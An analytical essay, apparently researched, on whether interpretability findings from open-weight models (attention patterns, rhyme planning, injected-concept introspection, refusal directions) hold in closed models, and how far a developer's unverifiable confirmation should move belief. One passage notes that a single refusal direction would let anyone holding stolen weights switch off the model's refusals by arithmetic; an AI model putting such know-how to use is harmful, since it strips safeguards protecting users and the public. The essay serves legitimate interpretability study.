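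Trott acknowledges that his experiment measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. It therefore does not establish correspondence on the functional axis, the one he considers essential. Researchers can easily omit the functional comparison by accident, because attention patterns are much easier to compare than causal effects.

### Surrogate fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues compared both and found that the two diverge. They define surrogate fidelity as how well a measurement in an open-weight model (the surrogate) predicts the same measurement in another model (the target). Researchers can measure part of it for a closed target without the developer's help.

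They begin with the log-odds, $\ell(x) = z \cdot v$, which is the probe score an outsider gets by subtracting the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". Here $v$ is again the yes-minus-no direction. Next they delete one segment of the prompt at a time, usually a sentence, and record how much the log-odds change. This is the leave-one-out attribution of segment $i$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the prompt without it:

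$$\Delta\ell(x, i) = \ell(x) - \ell(\tilde{x}_i) = \Delta z \cdot v$$

Suppose two models are given a passage about a bridge and both answer "yes, cars may use it" with log-odds of 4. Deleting the second sentence lowers the log-odds to 0 in one model and 3.5 in the other, so that sentence's attribution is 4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Both models gave the same answer to the full passage, but only one relied heavily on that sentence.

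Each fidelity measure is an $r^2$, the squared correlation between a list of values from the surrogate, $S$, and the matching list from the target, $T$. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. The choice of a straight line has a geometric reason. Suppose the target's final activations were a linear transformation of the surrogate's, $z_T = A z_S$, and the transformation also matched up the two yes-minus-no directions, so that $A^\top v_T = c\,v_S$ for some number $c$. Then

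$$\ell_T = A z_S \cdot v_T = z_S \cdot A^\top v_T = c\,\ell_S$$

and $r^2$ would be 1. A low $r^2$ rules out this simple kind of correspondence, though not subtler ones.

Chlenski and colleagues applied the measures to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 deletable segments. In the table, $\alpha$ is a model's average attention to each segment.

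| Fidelity | Formula | What a high value would mean | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $r^2(\ell_S,\ \ell_T)$ | The models lean toward yes or no on the same questions | 0.669, open to closed |
| Attribution | $r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | The same deletions move both models' answers | 0.404, open to closed |
| Mechanistic: magnitude | $r^2(\lVert\Delta z_S\rVert,\ \lVert\Delta z_T\rVert)$ | The same deletions disturb the final activations most | 0.843, open to open |
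| Mechanistic: alignment | $r^2(\cos(\Delta z_S, v_S),\ \cos(\Delta z_T, v_T))$ | The disturbances point the same way relative to yes-minus-no | 0.201, open to open |
| Mechanistic: attention | $r^2(\alpha_S,\ \alpha_T)$ | The models attend to the same segments | 0.904, open to open |
| Cross-level | $r^2(\alpha_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)$ | The surrogate's attention predicts which deletions move the target's answer | 0.001, open to closed |

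The first two rows suggest that models often agree on an answer while disagreeing about why, which is how Chlenski and colleagues first put it. But part of the gap comes from pooling questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. Suppose model A's log-odds are 2, 3 and 4 on three yes questions and −4, −3 and −2 on three no questions, while model B's are 3, 2 and 3, then −3, −2 and −3. Across all six questions, $r^2$ is 0.90, but within each group of three it is 0, because the models agree only on which questions to answer yes.

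Something like this happened with Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, whose pooled prediction fidelity of 0.66 fell to 0.42 among questions whose true answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose answer was "false". Over all pairs of models, separating the questions this way nearly closed the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity. Prediction fidelity was 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false", while attribution fidelity was 0.428 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, though they warn that this selects an unusual part of the data. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of agreement is very strong. An attribution fidelity of 0.4 is far above chance (shuffled attributions gave 0.175) but far below the result of comparing a model with a repeat of itself (at least 0.913).

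Agreement also depends on how much text is deleted at a time. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered median attribution fidelity across all pairs from 0.451 to 0.168, while prediction fidelity stayed at about 0.72.

The attention results matter most for judging a developer's statement. Attention patterns were nearly identical across open models, even for a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters that matched the others on little else. But these patterns barely predicted which deletions would change an answer. If OpenAI reported that a GPT model attends to the same parts of a prompt as Llama does, the same would be true of almost any two models. Chlenski and colleagues found that signals requiring white-box access were less informative about causes than deletions anyone can make through an API, which they call an access-validity inversion.

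An outsider can sometimes tell in advance that a surrogate will do well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate which group a prompt was in.

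None of this reveals the internal mechanism of a closed model, since nobody outside OpenAI can compute the three mechanistic measures for GPT-4o. Even perfect attribution fidelity would show only that the same sentences shift both models' answers proportionally, which could happen with two different circuits. Chlenski and colleagues note that deletions suit claims about which input matters but may not suit claims about circuits. Their tests also cover only questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas most interpretability findings concern open-ended text. The newest flagship models return no log-probabilities, so outsiders can't compute even the measures in the first two rows for them.

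### Poetry planning

Outsiders can't test an open-model finding inside Claude. But Anthropic has published detailed claims about Claude's mechanisms, and anyone can look for the same mechanisms in open-weight models.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the evidence. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates what a model's layers compute with a large set of features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green" at each position in the prompt in turn, and the ending changed only when they did this at the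 newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

Jacopin broke this result into three claims: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. Only the last two are evidence of planning, because a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also have a single position where the intervention works, just before the rhyme.

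He tested the claims on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, exactly one position had an effect, so a plot of the effect against position has the same flat line and single spike as Anthropic's, but the spike is in a different place. In a wider set of 444 tests, 247 had a detectable effect, always at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Only two of the seven combinations changed the output enough to matter, raising the injected word's probability to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was much smaller, so we can learn little about rhyme from the spike's location.

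To give planning a better chance, Jacopin cut the prompt off at the newline, so the model had to write the whole line. When he steered Gemma there, the injected word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the original rhyme continued. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected "around" and still rhymes with the poem's "about". The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group, his planned measure of success, rose from 21 to 38, but some of those lines merely repeated the injected word. Among lines that did not contain it, the count fell from 17 to 0.

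This null result could mean that Jacopin steered with the wrong features. Anthropic found its features by tracing backwards from a particular completion, while Jacopin searched for features that push the output toward rhyming words, which could miss a plan stored in another form. He therefore ran a test without a transcoder. He took two poems that differed only in the last word before the newline, and so in their rhyme, and copied the newline's activations at every layer from one to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. He ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama did not rhyme reliably enough.

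Jacopin writes that he reproduced the "shape, not its mechanism" of Anthropic's figure. He reports that he did not recover planning at the newline, but he does not claim to have refuted it. He estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning may appear only in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, provide some evidence that it does. Ameisen works at Anthropic, and Hanna did the work in its fellows program. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the model to produce the planned word later (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits (backward planning). In their simplest task, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" is coming. Among five Qwen3 models, the smallest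 two always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Deleting such features made the models choose "an" less often, and amplifying them fivefold fixed many of the failures, including in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The result on rhyming couplets was mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model finish each line while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so it had not built the steered lines to lead up to that rhyme.

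Jacopin's introduction credits Hanna and Ameisen with reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3. That is correct if planning means settling on a rhyme early, but not by Hanna and Ameisen's own definition of planning. Even specialists who have all the details can disagree about whether this finding held, and a one-sentence confirmation from a developer would be much harder to interpret.

Hanna and Ameisen also mention a more successful transfer in passing. They write that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B "look similar" to those Anthropic found in Claude, a far larger model. This would be agreement on the relational axis, though they do not measure the similarity.

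### Detecting an injected concept

Whether a claim about introspection holds can depend on the criterion and the layer, even within a single open model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations. To get a vector for each of 50 concepts, he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added one of the vectors to the activations while the model read the question and answered.

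A trial counted as a success if the model coherently claimed to detect a thought and correctly named the concept, both before its own output could have revealed it. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the vectors make the model more likely to say yes to anything.

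An independent researcher later repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest downloadable Llama model, and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. The model wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept when injections were weak, and named the concept amid gibberish when they were strong. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's training.

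The 400 trials are less decisive than they sound. They covered two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two prompts, so each combination had only 20 trials. If Llama matched Opus's 20% at only one combination, it would fail all 20 trials there about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). If its rate there were 5%, it would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have made it less tolerant of injections.

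*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same Llama model and Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Llama claimed to detect a thought in 31.7% of injection trials and named the right concept in 12.9%. Qwen's best figures were 53.9% and 13.9%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in trials without an injection.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The failed replication mainly tested layer 84 of 126, because Claude's best layer was about two thirds of the way through, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama did best at layer 30 and had a detection rate of only 4.3% at layer 70. In Trott's terms, the failed replication tested for agreement on the functional axis while assuming agreement on the positional axis. The two studies also scored answers differently. Lederman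 and Mahowald counted only coherent answers when calculating their rates, and included some settings that produced few of them, so their 12.9% is not comparable with Opus's 20%.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that a model has detected which concept was injected when it names the right one. When Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. When Lederman and Mahowald made the model output the concept word beforehand, correct naming increased more than detection did. They conclude that the models detect something unusual but not what it is, and that the models name the right concept only because steering toward a concept such as "bread" makes a model talk about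 bread.

Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, models with an injected thought were as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that they had. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still find more detection than these controls can explain, but only at some layers.

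Two models can have the same ability and still respond differently to the same intervention. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of detection in two open models, Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding a document with background information about introspection to the prompt helped Qwen but reduced Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a team that includes Anthropic fellows and staff, reports that Gemma 3 27B has "gate" features that by default make it answer no. An injection activates "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. The base version of Gemma, trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, lacks this circuit and claims to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. Among checkpoints of OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared after training on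 pairs of better and worse answers. Lindsey had also found that base models showed no net ability. The behaviour therefore arises at roughly the same stage of training in Claude, Gemma and OLMo.

The circuit may differ between Gemma and Claude. Lindsey did not identify one in Claude. In the 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he suggests that some mechanism might react whenever activations deviate from what is normal for the context, which would fit well with the evidence carriers in Gemma. Only Anthropic can look for gate features in Opus.

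Researchers also dispute what a successful replication would show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately but questions what that detection consists of. A model might represent its own state, or it might respond to an irregularity in its processing and describe it as a thought because the prompt invites that description. Lindsey admits that his experiments do not directly demonstrate that models represent their own states. Llama could therefore give the same kinds of answers as Claude without representing its own state, even though most readers would take "Claude's introspection holds in Llama" to mean that it does.

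### Controlling an internal state

Another of Lindsey's experiments gave much more consistent results across models. He asked Claude to copy out a sentence and either think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not think about it. He measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the vector for that word. In every Claude model he tested, the similarity was higher when he told the model to think about the word.

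A later replication found the same gap in all 14 open-weight models it covered, which came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families and ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gap did not clearly grow or shrink with size. In the newer Claude models, the word's representation fades before the last layer. The replication found this fading most clearly in the two largest Qwen models and not at all in Tulu.

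This is about as good as a cross-model check gets, but it made the finding seem less remarkable than when only one company had reported it. If a model with 0.3 billion parameters can do it, the ability probably doesn't require anything like self-awareness. The replicators favour a simpler explanation, also raised by Lindsey, that the instruction marks the word as worth attending to. They did not trace the attention heads involved, so they can only guess that the models share a mechanism.

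### What to assume before a developer speaks

Before a developer comments, an outsider needs to estimate how likely a finding is to hold in a proprietary model. A confirmation or silence from the developer would then raise or lower this prior probability. The evidence supports different priors for different senses of "holds".

If researchers have found a direction in several open model families, it is reasonable to start well above even odds that a proprietary model has one with the same function. The refusal direction appeared in 13 open models and internal state control in 14, and the misaligned persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o had counterparts in Llama and Qwen. Trott's reasoning about induction heads also applies, since mechanisms that help with a task every model is trained on are the most likely to recur. Every large developer trains its models to predict text and to refuse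 some requests.

An outsider should consider the details of a finding much less likely to hold in another model. Previous-token heads moved between layers when only the random seed changed, and the best layer for detecting injections differed greatly between Claude and Llama. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction separating characters was similar in three models, but less important directions quickly diverged. Effect sizes seem no more stable. If erasing one direction at 60% depth removes 95% of refusals in one model, an outsider could reasonably expect such a direction to exist in another, but not expect the depth or the percentage to be the same.

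The evidence on circuits is too thin to support much confidence that findings do or do not hold in another model. Hanna and Ameisen's remark about multi-step reasoning is encouraging. Jacopin found no planned-word features, but the models tested may have been too small. If Claude can do something that a 2-billion-parameter model cannot, that does not show that Claude lacks the mechanisms found in open models. A mechanism that strengthens as open models grow is more likely to exist in a frontier model than one that appears only in small models, though differences in later training could still remove it.

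Any transfer rate calculated by counting successes and failures would depend on choices that nobody has agreed on. Poetry planning counts as a success when judged by the shape of the curve but as a failure when judged by the planned-word features. Injection detection in Llama 3.1 405B failed in one study and partly succeeded in another. Some results arguably should not count at all. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections after being trained to do so, and points out that such training may install a new mechanism instead of revealing one the model already had.

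The cases are also few, and they were not chosen at random. Researchers retested these claims because they were famous and Anthropic had described them in enough detail to copy. Most of the tests used the same few model families, so they are not independent. Trott adds that the available models were built for commercial or research purposes and do not represent the range of possible models. Even if the four cases were a random sample and three of the findings transferred, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true transfer rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

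The introspection and poetry cases also concern transfer from Claude to open models, while an outsider wants to know about transfer from open models to Claude. To estimate how often open-model findings transfer, someone would have to draw them at random from the published literature, decide in advance what would count as holding, and test them all in a proprietary model. Only that model's developer could run the tests or give someone else access to run them.

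## How much a developer's confirmation is worth

Suppose Anthropic published a single sentence about the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open models: "We see the same thing in Claude." An outsider who reads this and concludes that Claude has a refusal direction is relying on four premises:

- Anthropic ran the check on the model it is talking about
- the check can tell a model that has the direction from one that lacks it
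- Anthropic means what the reader takes it to mean
- Anthropic reported the result accurately and sincerely

If a premise fails, the outsider should return to her prior, because she has lost her reason to change her mind but hasn't learned that Claude lacks the direction. For example, if she gives each of the four premises a 90% chance and treats them as independent, there is about a 66% chance that all four are true. If her prior was 50%, she should now put the probability that Claude has the direction at roughly 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83. Even though each premise looks fairly safe, there is still about a one in six chance that Claude lacks the direction.

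### Objections to the premises

The person who makes such a statement may not have run the experiment. This is normal in science. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophy paper about relying on experts, describes a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many co-authors of such an article don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Similarly, an Anthropic employee who mentions the refusal direction on a podcast could be repeating what someone on another team told him. That team might also have used an early version of the model, as Anthropic did for its white-box work on Claude Mythos Preview.

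On the other hand, Anthropic is at least in a position to know whether a finding holds in Claude. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the traffic. It is reasonable to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Outsiders who talk about Claude's activations are like the blindfolded speaker, but Anthropic can see the activations. Finding a candidate direction also takes little more than running a few hundred prompts and averaging the activations, so a developer that claims to have done this probably did, though the reader may still wonder which model it used.

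The premise that the check works is harder to defend. Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction may stop it from giving useful answers, which a careless grader could count as refusal. A test that measures only where an intervention works can also mislead, as Jacopin's random features showed.

A developer can estimate how often its check goes wrong by steering with random directions of the same length or by running the check on a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse. It can also try the check on open models already known to have a refusal direction. But a reader who has only the one-sentence confirmation has to guess the error rates.

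The reader may also take the developer to be claiming more than it intended, since "the same thing" could mean anything from a shared behaviour to a shared circuit. She can avoid this by believing only the weakest claim that fits the words. Suppose she gives Claude a 50% chance of having a refusal direction, and thinks that half of the models with such a direction compute it as Llama does. If the confirmation raises her probability for the direction to 80%, her probability for a shared circuit rises only from 25% to 40%, assuming Anthropic would have written the same sentence whether or not Claude shared the circuit.

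The objection to Anthropic's sincerity is that the company sells Claude. Hardwig generally thinks that laymen should defer to experts, but he allows them to refuse on the grounds that the expert may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be covering for colleagues.

A lie would be risky for a developer because many employees would know, and some might leave and talk about it. Confirming a finding also doesn't always serve the developer's interests. If a single direction controls refusal in Claude, anyone who stole the weights could switch off a safeguard with simple arithmetic, so confirming this would not be good publicity. A claim that a developer's deception detector works deserves more suspicion, because it makes the developer look good.

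Honest mistakes worry me less in theory than lies do, one might think, but they are probably more common.

Machery's *Science Without Trust* (2025) retells the story of a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral fellow's original data after his exciting first results. She presented his findings in good faith and later discovered that he had made up the data. Outside reviewers have also found mistakes in answers that AI developers gave them in private.

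### Bayes' rule

The calculation with four premises treated the check as either perfect or useless. Bayes' rule handles the cases in between. Let $H$ be the claim that the model has the mechanism and $E$ the developer's confirmation. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that the model has the mechanism after the confirmation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the confirmation is if the model has the mechanism than if it doesn't. If the ratio is 1, the confirmation leaves the odds unchanged.

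Suppose the prior probability that a finding holds in the developer's model is 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1. The check detects a mechanism 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false positive 20% of the time when it is absent. If the developer runs the check once and reports the result honestly, a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. It raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Equivalently, if 100 of 200 findings hold in the developer's model, the check comes out positive for 80 of those and for 20 of the others, so 80 of the 100 positive results are correct.

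The answer depends heavily on the prior. The same check raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.31 and a prior of 0.8 to 0.94. An outsider who doubts that Claude shares a particular circuit with Llama should therefore still doubt it after a confirmation of this quality. These error rates are made up for illustration, and a real check could be much better or much worse.

### Trying several versions of the check

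A developer can usually run a check in several ways, choosing among layers, sets of prompts, steering strengths and graders. Suppose it tries five versions whose errors are independent, and announces that the finding holds if any of them succeeds. At least one version will succeed almost always if the mechanism is present ($1 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.9997$), but also about two thirds of the time if it is absent ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.672$). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5 and the posterior to about 0.60.

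The reporting rule causes the damage. The table shows what a reader with a prior of 0.5 should conclude from the same five versions under other rules.

| What the developer reports | Probability if present | Probability if absent | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only version it ran succeeded | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "It holds", if any of five succeeded | 0.9997 | 0.672 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
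| "It holds", if at least three of five succeeded | 0.942 | 0.058 | 16.3 | 0.94 |
| Exactly one of five succeeded | 0.0064 | 0.4096 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Suppose only one of the five versions worked. A developer that reports "it holds" raises the reader's probability that the finding holds from 0.5 to 0.60, while one that reports "one of five" lowers it to 0.015, though neither has lied about a result. In practice, versions that share prompts or code tend to fail together, so running five versions and reporting only "it holds" is less misleading than this example suggests. For the same reason, five successes are weaker evidence than they would be if the versions were independent.

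Developers have a good reason to search several layers, since the same mechanism can sit at different layers in different models. A developer can use half of its prompts to find the best layer, then run the check once at that layer with the other half. If this final check has the error rates above, the likelihood ratio of a pass is again 4, however many layers the developer searched.

### How often a developer checks and publishes

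One might think that a confirmation is worth less if the developer seldom checks open-model findings or seldom publishes what it learns. This is wrong in the simplest case. Let $c$ be the probability that the developer runs the check, $p$ the probability that it publishes a positive result, $t$ the rate of true positives and $f$ the rate of false positives. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} = \frac{c \cdot p \cdot t}{c \cdot p \cdot f} = \frac{t}{f}$$

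If the developer checks 30% of findings and publishes 10% of its positive results, an outsider sees a confirmation with probability 0.024 if the mechanism is present and 0.006 if it is absent. Both probabilities are small, but their ratio is still 4.

The cancellation works only if the developer is equally likely to run the check, and to publish a positive result, whether or not the mechanism is there. Suppose the team repeats the experiment before publishing, which removes many false positives. If it publishes 10% of its true positives and 5% of its false ones, the ratio doubles to 8 and the posterior rises to 0.89. If bugs tend to produce dramatic results and the developer prefers to publish those, the ratio could instead halve, which would put the posterior at 0.67.

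A preference for flattering findings doesn't automatically lower the ratio. It mostly affects which findings outsiders hear about. It does lower the ratio if the team looks harder for errors in unwelcome results than in welcome ones, because false but welcome results then get through more often. (When a developer says nothing, $c$ and $p$ no longer cancel, so an outsider has to estimate them.)

So far the developer has reported only results it obtained. Now suppose there is a probability $d$ that it would announce success whatever the check showed, whether from self-interest or carelessness. If an outsider asks it directly, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is

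$$\frac{(1-d)\,t + d}{(1-d)\,f + d}$$

With the original check and $d = 0.1$, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.9, and the posterior falls from 0.80 to 0.75. At $d = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.5. A confirmation from a developer that honestly tries five versions and reports any success is therefore about as informative as one from a developer that ignores its result half the time.

The formula also limits the likelihood ratio to $1/d$, its value for a perfect check ($t = 1$ and $f = 0$). If an outsider suspects that the developer would say "yes" regardless one time in ten, she can't give its bare "yes" a likelihood ratio above 10. To raise this limit, the developer would have to give her a reason to lower $d$, such as a way to check its answer.

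### Three views of a statement nobody can check

Few scientists claim outright that an uncheckable statement is no evidence, though some people would object to putting a developer's unsupported statement into Bayes' rule, because science is supposed to rest on evidence that others can inspect. Among the works considered here, *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* (Alberts and Kamb, 2016) comes closest to that claim. It is an editorial by a biochemist and a research executive at the drug company Amgen. They write that "science depends on observations that are verifiable", and that this makes science self-correcting. They want companies to publish their methods and data so that other scientists can compare datasets and draw their own conclusions. This is a standard for the scientific record, and a scientist can hold it and still believe what a colleague says in conversation.

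Hardwig, by contrast, argues that a person can rationally believe an expert's conclusion if he has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat has a particular diagnosis, but he has not seen the evidence for either and might not understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, so would be a large share of the beliefs in any complex society. He extends this to scientists, who depend on colleagues for most of what they use. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, cites Hardwig's later paper, from 1991, for the point that much research would take too long or cost too much for any one scientist. Goldman notes that Hardwig calls such reliance on others at least partly blind in the same paper.

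Oddly, Hardwig agrees with the strict view about the word "evidence". He argues that learning that an expert has reasons for a claim gives a layman a good reason to believe it, but not evidence that it is true, because the case for the claim is no stronger than before the layman heard about it. That is true of the total evidence that exists, since Anthropic learns nothing new about Claude from its own sentence. But an outsider's evidence can improve, because Anthropic is more likely to make the statement if Claude has the direction than if it doesn't. Goldman treats an expert's belief as evidence in this Bayesian sense. Much of the dispute over whether a confirmation "is evidence" therefore arises because some people count all the evidence that exists and others count only the evidence an outsider has.

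Hardwig's argument also probably doesn't cover AI developers. He thinks a layman should defer to an expert because the layman would judge the question worse. But a university interpretability researcher may be as competent as her counterpart at Anthropic, and lack only access to Claude. She is more like the juror Goldman describes, who listens to an eyewitness and can ask whether the witness was present and had good eyesight. Hardwig also thinks that bias matters less among scientific peers because "they will be found out", but a developer that makes a mistaken claim about its own model may never be found out.

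Goldman best represents the view that an unverifiable statement deserves some weight, but not full weight. He contrasts his approach with that of the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a bare assertion gives the listener some reason to believe it, even if she knows nothing about the speaker. Without trying to refute them, Goldman points out that what she learns about the speaker can strengthen or destroy that reason. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts. These also apply to a developer's confirmation.

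| Goldman's kind of evidence | What an outsider has in the case of a developer |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Nothing if the confirmation is one sentence; a good deal if it is a full study |
| Agreement from other experts | Little, since experts outside the company can't examine the model |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Usually strong, since many of the staff have published respected work |
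| Interests and biases | A commercial stake, whose direction depends on the finding |
| Track record | Only claims that outsiders could later test, mostly about open models |

Goldman's novice can also watch two experts debate and see which one fails to answer the other. Only the developer can examine a proprietary model's activations, so nobody else can use them to rebut the developer's claim.

As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may have funded research on more promising drugs. Still, readers should give more weight to an unfavourable conclusion from a company-funded study than to a favourable one. By the same reasoning,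 they should trust a developer's statement about a finding more if it makes the developer's model look unsafe than if it makes the model look safe.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Claims about proprietary models seldom become checkable in this way. An outsider can rerun Anthropic's experiments on Llama and Qwen, and if the results replicate, that is some reason to trust its work on Claude. But Anthropic knows in advance which claims outsiders can test, and may take more care over them.

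Repeated confirmations require similar care. Goldman shows that a second expert who agrees with the first adds something only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two experts' statements, their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose an Anthropic researcher reports a result with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a colleague who hasn't seen the data repeats it in a talk. If the colleague had a 40% chance of repeating it whether or not it was true, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the combined ratio is still 4. If the colleague had instead run an equally good check independently, the combined ratio would be 16, which would raise a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.94. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each be describing their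 own models, so their confirmations would support the general claim that the mechanism recurs in large models but provide little direct evidence about Claude.

Machery suggests that one can use a statement without believing it. He distinguishes trusting a scientist, which means assuming she has good reasons for what she reports, from relying on her, which means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters even though he knows they will miss more often than not. Machery is writing about relations between scientists, but the distinction also fits developers' confirmations well. An outsider could take Anthropic's confirmation as a reason to study the refusal direction further while suspending judgement on whether Claude has it.

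The three views differ less than they appear to about what an individual should believe. Alberts and Kamb could accept that she should move from 0.5 to 0.7, and Goldman could accept that a journal shouldn't print the confirmation as an established result. They disagree more seriously about whether being unable to check a statement is itself a reason to discount it. Hardwig would probably say that it isn't, since people rarely check what experts tell them anyway. The strict view has the better answer. A statement that outsiders could check is worth more even if nobody checks it, because a developer that knows they could catch an error has a reason to run more controls and choose its words carefully, which lowers both $f$ and $d$.

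### Amgen and Bayer

Drug companies have made uncheckable statements about other people's research before. In 2012, Begley and Ellis reported in *Nature* that Amgen scientists, including Begley, had tried over the previous decade to confirm published findings before building on them. They classed 53 of the papers as landmark studies, choosing ones that described something completely new, and confirmed the findings of 6 (11%).

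When a finding failed to replicate, the team tried to contact the original researchers, discuss the discrepancy, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in their laboratory. In the studies that replicated, the researchers had paid close attention to controls and investigator bias and had described the complete data set. In the studies that did not, researchers often knew which samples had been treated when they analysed the results, and often presented the results of a single experiment. Some admitted presenting experiments that supported their hypothesis but did not reflect all their data.

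Bayer had published a similar report in 2011. Its researchers surveyed the company's scientists, and 23 laboratory heads supplied data on 67 projects. The published results fully matched Bayer's in only about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project considerably or, more often, ended it. Different cell lines or test formats didn't seem to explain the failures, since even exact repetitions of published procedures produced discrepancies. Findings published in prestigious journals or by several independent groups were not significantly more likely to hold up.

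Mullard (2017) pointed out in *Cancer reproducibility project yields first results* that neither company released its raw data or identified the papers. Begley and Ellis thus asked academic researchers to publish entire data sets while asking readers to accept Amgen's 11% on the company's word. The four premises help readers judge that figure. There was little reason to doubt that Amgen ran the experiments, or that the test was demanding, since the team contacted the original authors.

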